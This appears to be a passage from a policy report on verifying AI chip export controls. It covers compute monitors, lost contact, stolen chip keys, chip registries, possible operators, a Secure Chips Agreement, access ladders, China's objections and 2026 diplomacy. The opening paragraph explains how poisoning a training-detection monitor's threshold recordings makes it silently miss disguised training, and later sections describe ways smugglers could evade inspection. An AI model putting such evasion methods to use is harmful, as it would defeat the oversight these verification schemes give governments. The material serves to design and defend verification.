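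A monitor that silently misses cheating is more dangerous. Kimpson's program learned from recordings made on the owner's chip, and an owner could secretly train a model while the verifier was recording. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 stretches of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, the program completely stopped detecting one form of disguised training. It raised no extra alarms and still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested that it worked. Over several years, this failure would look like an excellent record. Verifiers should therefore keep the original recordings, make new ones at unannounced times, and test the monitor with both disguised and undisguised training.

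### Lost contact

Chips often stop responding for innocent reasons. Rahman cites Meta, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the site in the example, with 100,000 chips, would have about 4,300 failures a quarter. Most should be temporary. If the site replaced chips at the American supercomputing center's rate of 0.45 percent a year, it would replace only about 110 a quarter.

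If a chip did not respond, the landmark server would first try again, preferably by another route. If the chip still had not responded after a few days, the owner would have to report whether it was off, under repair or broken. The owner would keep broken chips until an inspector had seen them. If failures are independent, the quarterly number of failures should usually fall within about 20 of 110, so 150 would justify a visit. Failures are not always independent, since a burst pipe can ruin a whole row of servers, but an inspector can see the damage.

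Losing contact with the whole site is more urgent because its 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The verifier would have to ask for an explanation within hours and get an inspector to the site within days. It should record the period without contact as unexplained in the balance until someone can account for it.

### Stolen keys

Someone who extracts a chip's private key can sign new statements in its name but can't change the old ones, because later hashes depend on them. The log can also reveal some copied keys. If every statement from a chip must contain the hash of its previous statement, the chip and the holder of the copied key will soon sign conflicting continuations of the log. A careful smuggler would avoid this by responding only with the copied key, so inspectors would still need to examine randomly chosen chips in person.

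Once two statements conflict, the verifier would suspend the key and ask to see the chip. It would treat everything signed with the key since the last physical inspection as unproven and add the related hours to the unexplained remainder. It would record a new key only after an inspector had confirmed which chip held it.

This procedure would be very hard to apply if researchers found a flaw that exposed the keys of an entire generation of chips, because inspectors would have to visit millions of them. A thief who stole a manufacturer's key could do even more, such as register a cheap computer as an H100 and use it to respond to checks in place of a smuggled one. After the DigiNotar break-in, browsers rejected all the company's certificates and it went bankrupt within weeks, but governments could not treat Nvidia that way. If the factory's signature were also required, a thief would need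 two keys.

### Chips outside the record

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication to installation, so inspectors could compare the figures from each step. An H200, for example, needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a packaging plant received 606,000 stacks and registered 100,000 finished H200s, 6,000 stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 1,000 chips. Workers may have spoiled them during assembly, so inspectors would ask for the production records first, then for the scrap.

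Chips made before the record began would enter it mainly through their owners' declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests requiring large data centers to register too, possibly those that use more than 1 megawatt. If inspectors found an unregistered chip, they would use its serial number and the manufacturer's sales files to trace the last known holder. That holder would have to account for the chip, and inspectors could visit its other sites.

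Some old chips have no suitable key and can't get one through a software update. Rahman finds that the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, would often be the best choice for a cheater because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Cheaters could also combine old and new chips in one training run.

These chips can't sign evidence about themselves as newer chips can, so people would have to supply it. Inspectors could tag each chip, seal the rack, put a meter on its power cable and return at random times. If a tag were missing or a seal broken, they would ask the owner about it and then recount the whole rack. The system should label these entries as inspectors' reports so that nobody mistakes them for a chip's signature.

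Rules based only on speed can also miss clusters of old chips. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman therefore recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

### What would a clean record justify?

Suppose the site in the example has a clean record for three years. Inspectors have checked 230 random chips in each of the 12 quarters, 2,760 in all, and found every one. They could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 110 of the 100,000 chips had been missing for the whole period. The unexplained remainder must also have averaged below 2.7 percent to stay under 10²⁶ over the three years. At 5 percent it would have reached 1.9 × 10²⁶, and the record would not be clean, however few alarms there had been.

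If the monitors worked, the verifier could conclude that the registered chips had very probably stayed with their recorded holders and had not been used for a secret training run above the limit. This resembles the IAEA's narrower conclusion about declared nuclear material. The equivalent of the IAEA's broader conclusion would be that a country had no undeclared chips, and the verifier would also need evidence from factories, informers and intelligence agencies to reach it.

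The record would not rule out that someone had copied a model, or that a customer had used a permitted one for a few hundred dangerous requests. Its value would also depend on how fast training methods improved. 110 missing chips would need about 70 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine months.

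Three clean years are also limited evidence about the fourth. The owner would still have 100,000 chips that could complete a forbidden run in 29 days, and a government that planned to expel the inspectors would have good reason to keep its record clean until it did.

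## Who would run such a system, and why would states accept it?

A clean record helps a data center only if someone keeps it, judges it and rewards it, and governments care who does these jobs. Malaysia, for example, might admit an inspector from an international agency but turn away an American official who wanted to check the same racks.

### Three possible operators

The US government could start soonest, because its export law already covers most advanced chips wherever they go. But BIS would need help with the visits. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says end-use inspections have historically covered less than 1 percent of goods. It suggests a partnership among BIS, a chip company and an independent monitor.

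BIS could accredit private auditors for this role, testing their competence and barring any that did careless work. But an auditor that depends on a data center for next year's fee has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce this risk by collecting the fees itself, assigning auditors at random and repeating some of their visits. If an auditor faked 20 of its 200 visits in a year and BIS repeated 10 of the 200 at random, BIS would have about a two-thirds chance of repeating at least one of the fakes.

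A group of supplier states could run the record instead. Most of the companies essential to making advanced AI chips are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Like the nuclear suppliers, these states could agree on common terms, enforce them through their own laws and tell one another whom they had refused to supply. If they decided by consensus, any member could block a change. Taiwan, whose factories matter most, belongs to none of the existing export control groups, largely because most governments don't recognize it as a state.

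An international agency could send inspectors of many nationalities. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose that such an agency agree on a trusted design for monitoring hardware, oversee its production, keep a registry of chips and data centers, and decide which chips are powerful enough to be covered. Staff from each major bloc would be present at the factories and would examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

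| Operator | Who holds the data | Who judges a breach | Who can be refused chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government with accredited auditors | BIS; each auditor sees only the sites it visits | BIS | Any foreign buyer |
| Group of supplier states | Each government, which shares summaries with the others | The members together, though each issues its own licenses | Mainly buyers outside the group |
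| International agency | The agency, under confidentiality rules | A board of governments, using inspectors' reports | Nobody, unless supplier states act on its findings |

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Because an agency has no chips to withhold, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed pairing one with an agreement among suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, from 2024, describes how the parts would fit together:

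1. National regulators require companies to report their largest training runs in advance. They might later require permission and inspect data centers.
2. An International AI Agency turns the national rules into common standards and checks whether countries and companies meet them, at first remotely and eventually through visits.
3. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant.
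4. A country that fails can regain access by correcting the problem.

The agency would also help poorer countries obtain computing power and training, much as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology. This would give countries that will never build a leading model a reason to join.

Belfield contrasts this plan with one from Robert Trager and colleagues, whose agency would certify whole jurisdictions, as international bodies already do in aviation and shipping. The Trager plan would leave most of the judging to national regulators. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and computing clusters directly, which should make it harder for a government to protect a favored company.

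The agreement would cover only the most advanced AI chips, fewer than about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Suppliers could begin with a registry based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add a chain of custody with random audits, and later security features inside the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase. They could therefore build much of the record before anyone agreed to create an agency.

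Belfield expects countries to join partly because chips become outdated so quickly that nobody can stockpile enough to stay competitive. Members would also dislike a "compute haven", a country that attracted business by ignoring the rules, and would have little reason to sell it chips.

Parts of this argument are weaker now than they were in 2024. Belfield could then describe smuggling as relatively small, but that is hard to reconcile with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment. The point about outdated chips holds only for buyers who want the newest models. If a given capability takes fewer chips every year, a country that left the agreement with 100,000 old chips could do more with them over time. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would make the plan much less attractive.

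Belfield thought the agency would probably have to leave China out, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. The agreement would still offer China a possible way to get chips if it could give verifiable assurances. But an agency without China would mainly check that American allies and customers weren't passing chips on. It couldn't tell either the American or the Chinese government anything about training in the other's country.

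### Access in exchange for evidence

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, proposed a smaller step in 2025. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* starts from an exemption for small orders. A company in most countries could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, which would have cost about $42.5 million. A smuggler could set up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each and use the exemption through each one.

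Burga would have cut the limit to 200 chips a year in places with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, but kept it at 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as secure. To get a certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that BIS could regularly verify that the chip had not reached a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful there. The chip's protection would also have to resist tampering or reveal it. One certificate would cover every chip of the same design, and BIS could revoke it if someone found a way around the protection.

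The plan carries little risk for Washington because even if the protections failed completely, the limits would be no looser than before. It also puts the burden of proof on manufacturers, which know far more about their chips than BIS does. As a precedent, Burga cites a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. Cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard.

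The exemption that Burga wanted to amend disappeared with the AI Diffusion Rule, so the exact limits are out of date. BIS could still apply the principle to the licenses it now requires, for example by answering a Malaysian buyer faster if its chips respond to location checks.

The Atlantic Council calls a similar bargain under the Chip Security Act "trusted trade." Companies that can show where their chips are would keep exporting with little delay, while investigators concentrated on violators. The council says BIS would also have to consider a buyer's owners, senior managers and controls on cloud access, and would need more staff to monitor millions of data points a day. Burga's plan defines the reward as a number of chips. The reward under "trusted trade" is vague, so a buyer would find it hard to say what its good behavior had earned.

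### A ladder of access

Neither proposal rewards a buyer's own history. A ladder could do so by allowing larger shipments and lighter inspection as a clean record grew longer. BIS drafted a rule with three levels in early 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which relies on press reports. Orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the fewest conditions. Projects above 200,000 would have needed security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI. BIS withdrew the draft in March. Its levels depended on the size of the project, but a ladder based on history might look like this, with purely illustrative numbers:

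| Record needed | New H100-class chips a year | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 200 | Customer checks and pings |
| One clean year | Up to 1,700 | Pings and at least one surprise visit a year |
| Three clean years | Up to 20,000 | Pings, quarterly random counts and a compute balance |
| Five clean years | Up to 100,000 | The same counts and balance, with fewer scheduled visits |

A patient smuggler could climb the ladder honestly and then divert a large shipment. If Chinese buyers paid 50 percent above a normal price of $30,000, diverting 20,000 chips would bring in an extra $300 million. If the smuggler would otherwise earn $600 million from legal business over the following years, and would lose all of it if caught, diversion would pay on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below 50 percent. Inspectors could relax their checks only as long as that chance stayed above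 50 percent.

The threat of losing future sales would not deter a front company with no real business. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that a company had paying customers and that its chips were being used for real work before it moved up.

"Lighter inspection" can also be misleading. About 230 random checks would probably reveal a 1 percent loss at a site with either 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so the larger site needs far fewer checks per chip. But 1 percent is 100 chips at the smaller site and 1,000 at the larger one. Better training methods make every missing chip more useful, so it seems safer to reduce the number of scheduled visits than the number of chips checked.

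The record should also follow a company's owners. If a new subsidiary inherited its parent's place on the ladder, or a company kept its place after being acquired, buyers would soon be able to get a clean record by buying a company.

### What would companies and host countries gain?

Chip makers want to sell more, and verification could reopen markets that denial has closed. But a diverted chip brings its maker the same revenue as a legal one, and in October 2026 Nvidia called diversion insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae. A company that added tracking when its competitors did not might also lose customers to them. Requiring every manufacturer to add it would remove that disadvantage.

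Political pressure has also changed what the companies will accept. In 2025 Nvidia led lobbying against a bill to give American companies first chance to buy AI chips. Eastland reports that on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has more to lose from further denial, since it expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

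Malaysia wants data center investment without a reputation for smuggling. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. A ladder would help its honest companies distinguish themselves from shell companies. But many of its data centers serve Chinese customers, so checks on how chips are used would threaten more business than checks on where they are.

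The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already accepted demanding terms. According to Fudan University's account, it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. In 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A government that wants chips badly enough will evidently accept such terms. But demands for investment make it look as if Washington is selling access, which weakens its claim that the conditions are about security.

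Verification could let Washington make exports safer without much public spending. The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, which began inviting industry groups in April 2026 to propose packages of chips, models and security measures, would be a natural place for verification terms. But in November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, host countries will have much less to gain from admitting inspectors.

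### Would China accept it?

In the Fudan University analysis, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao describe American inspection as a threat to sovereignty. If US officials could enter a foreign data center and read its logs, they argue, the data center would come to resemble an American "enclave" on the host's soil. Companies would have to disclose their customers and perhaps the design of their models. Yao and Li expect Washington's role as gatekeeper to split AI development into two camps, one centered on the United States and the other forced to develop independently.

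They inferred some of the powers they describe from a draft that BIS never issued. But their main complaint does not depend on the details, because under any American system Washington would write the rules, decide who had broken them and hold the records.

Chinese leaders want to discuss the risks of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That same week, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing also has leverage, including over rare earth exports.

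Access to American chips may not be much of a reward for China either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A record that began with American exports would also miss China's own chips, so inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories, and Beijing would surely demand equal access to American data centers. That access would give China evidence about what American companies were training, which it can't get by buying chips.

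### The main objections

Even perfect verification can't stop permitted chips from helping a rival. Critics of India's nuclear exemption feared that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs, and the same could happen with computing power. If inspectors confirmed that a company in Shanghai used 50,000 H200s only to recommend products, the company would no longer need Huawei's chips for that work, and the army could use those chips instead. Only a limit on quantity addresses this. Burga would exclude China and Russia altogether, because a government with enough money and skill might also defeat the security features. The objection is much weaker for Malaysia, where Washington mainly worries about where the chips go and who rents them.

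Countries also have reason to distrust monitors from a single supplier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a version of the monitoring processor, with both installed in the same device, which would lock if their results differed. They think that doubling the cost of the security measures, for example from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, would be tolerable. Alternatively, each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips. All this would take years, but a buyer's government could address distrust of location checks sooner by running its own landmark servers and keeping a copy of the log.

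A buyer who accepts inspection may later face different terms, as India did at Tarapur. BIS announced its limits on remote access on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, and they apply to data centers already running. Suppliers could promise to honor signed contracts, as the nuclear suppliers did in 1992, or require several governments to approve any change. The risk also depends on the chip's design. A chip that only reports its location will keep working if relations worsen. Belfield also considers chips that would slow down or stop without regular approval from another party, and chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had agreed. Such features would make penalties more effective but leave the buyer more exposed to a change of policy.

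Verification deters nobody if breaches go unpunished. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* separates setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and warns that people will ignore rules that nobody enforces. A supplier can withhold the next generation of chips, but that also costs the supplier money, and Washington might hesitate to punish a country that had promised it $1.4 trillion. Suppliers could make the penalty automatic, as the "snapback" in the Iran deal nearly was. For example, a company might fall to the bottom of the ladder after two independent findings of diversion unless the suppliers voted to spare it. Like any cutoff of supply, this would do little against a government that already had all the chips it needed.

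### What governments agreed to in 2026

In September 2026 all G20 members, including the United States and China, backed an American approach that favors existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). That makes an international agency less likely in the near future.

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. The third principle is a form of verification that covers developers' safety practices, but Downing Street proposed no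 inspection of chips or data centers and did not explain how the experts would gain access.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on November 27–28, 2027. He will have to persuade Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

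In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular US-China dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share.

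When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details.

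None of these US–China understandings is known to include verification. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. An incident channel could still give officials on both sides practice in exchanging technical information. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree on limits for strategic missiles. Each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying.
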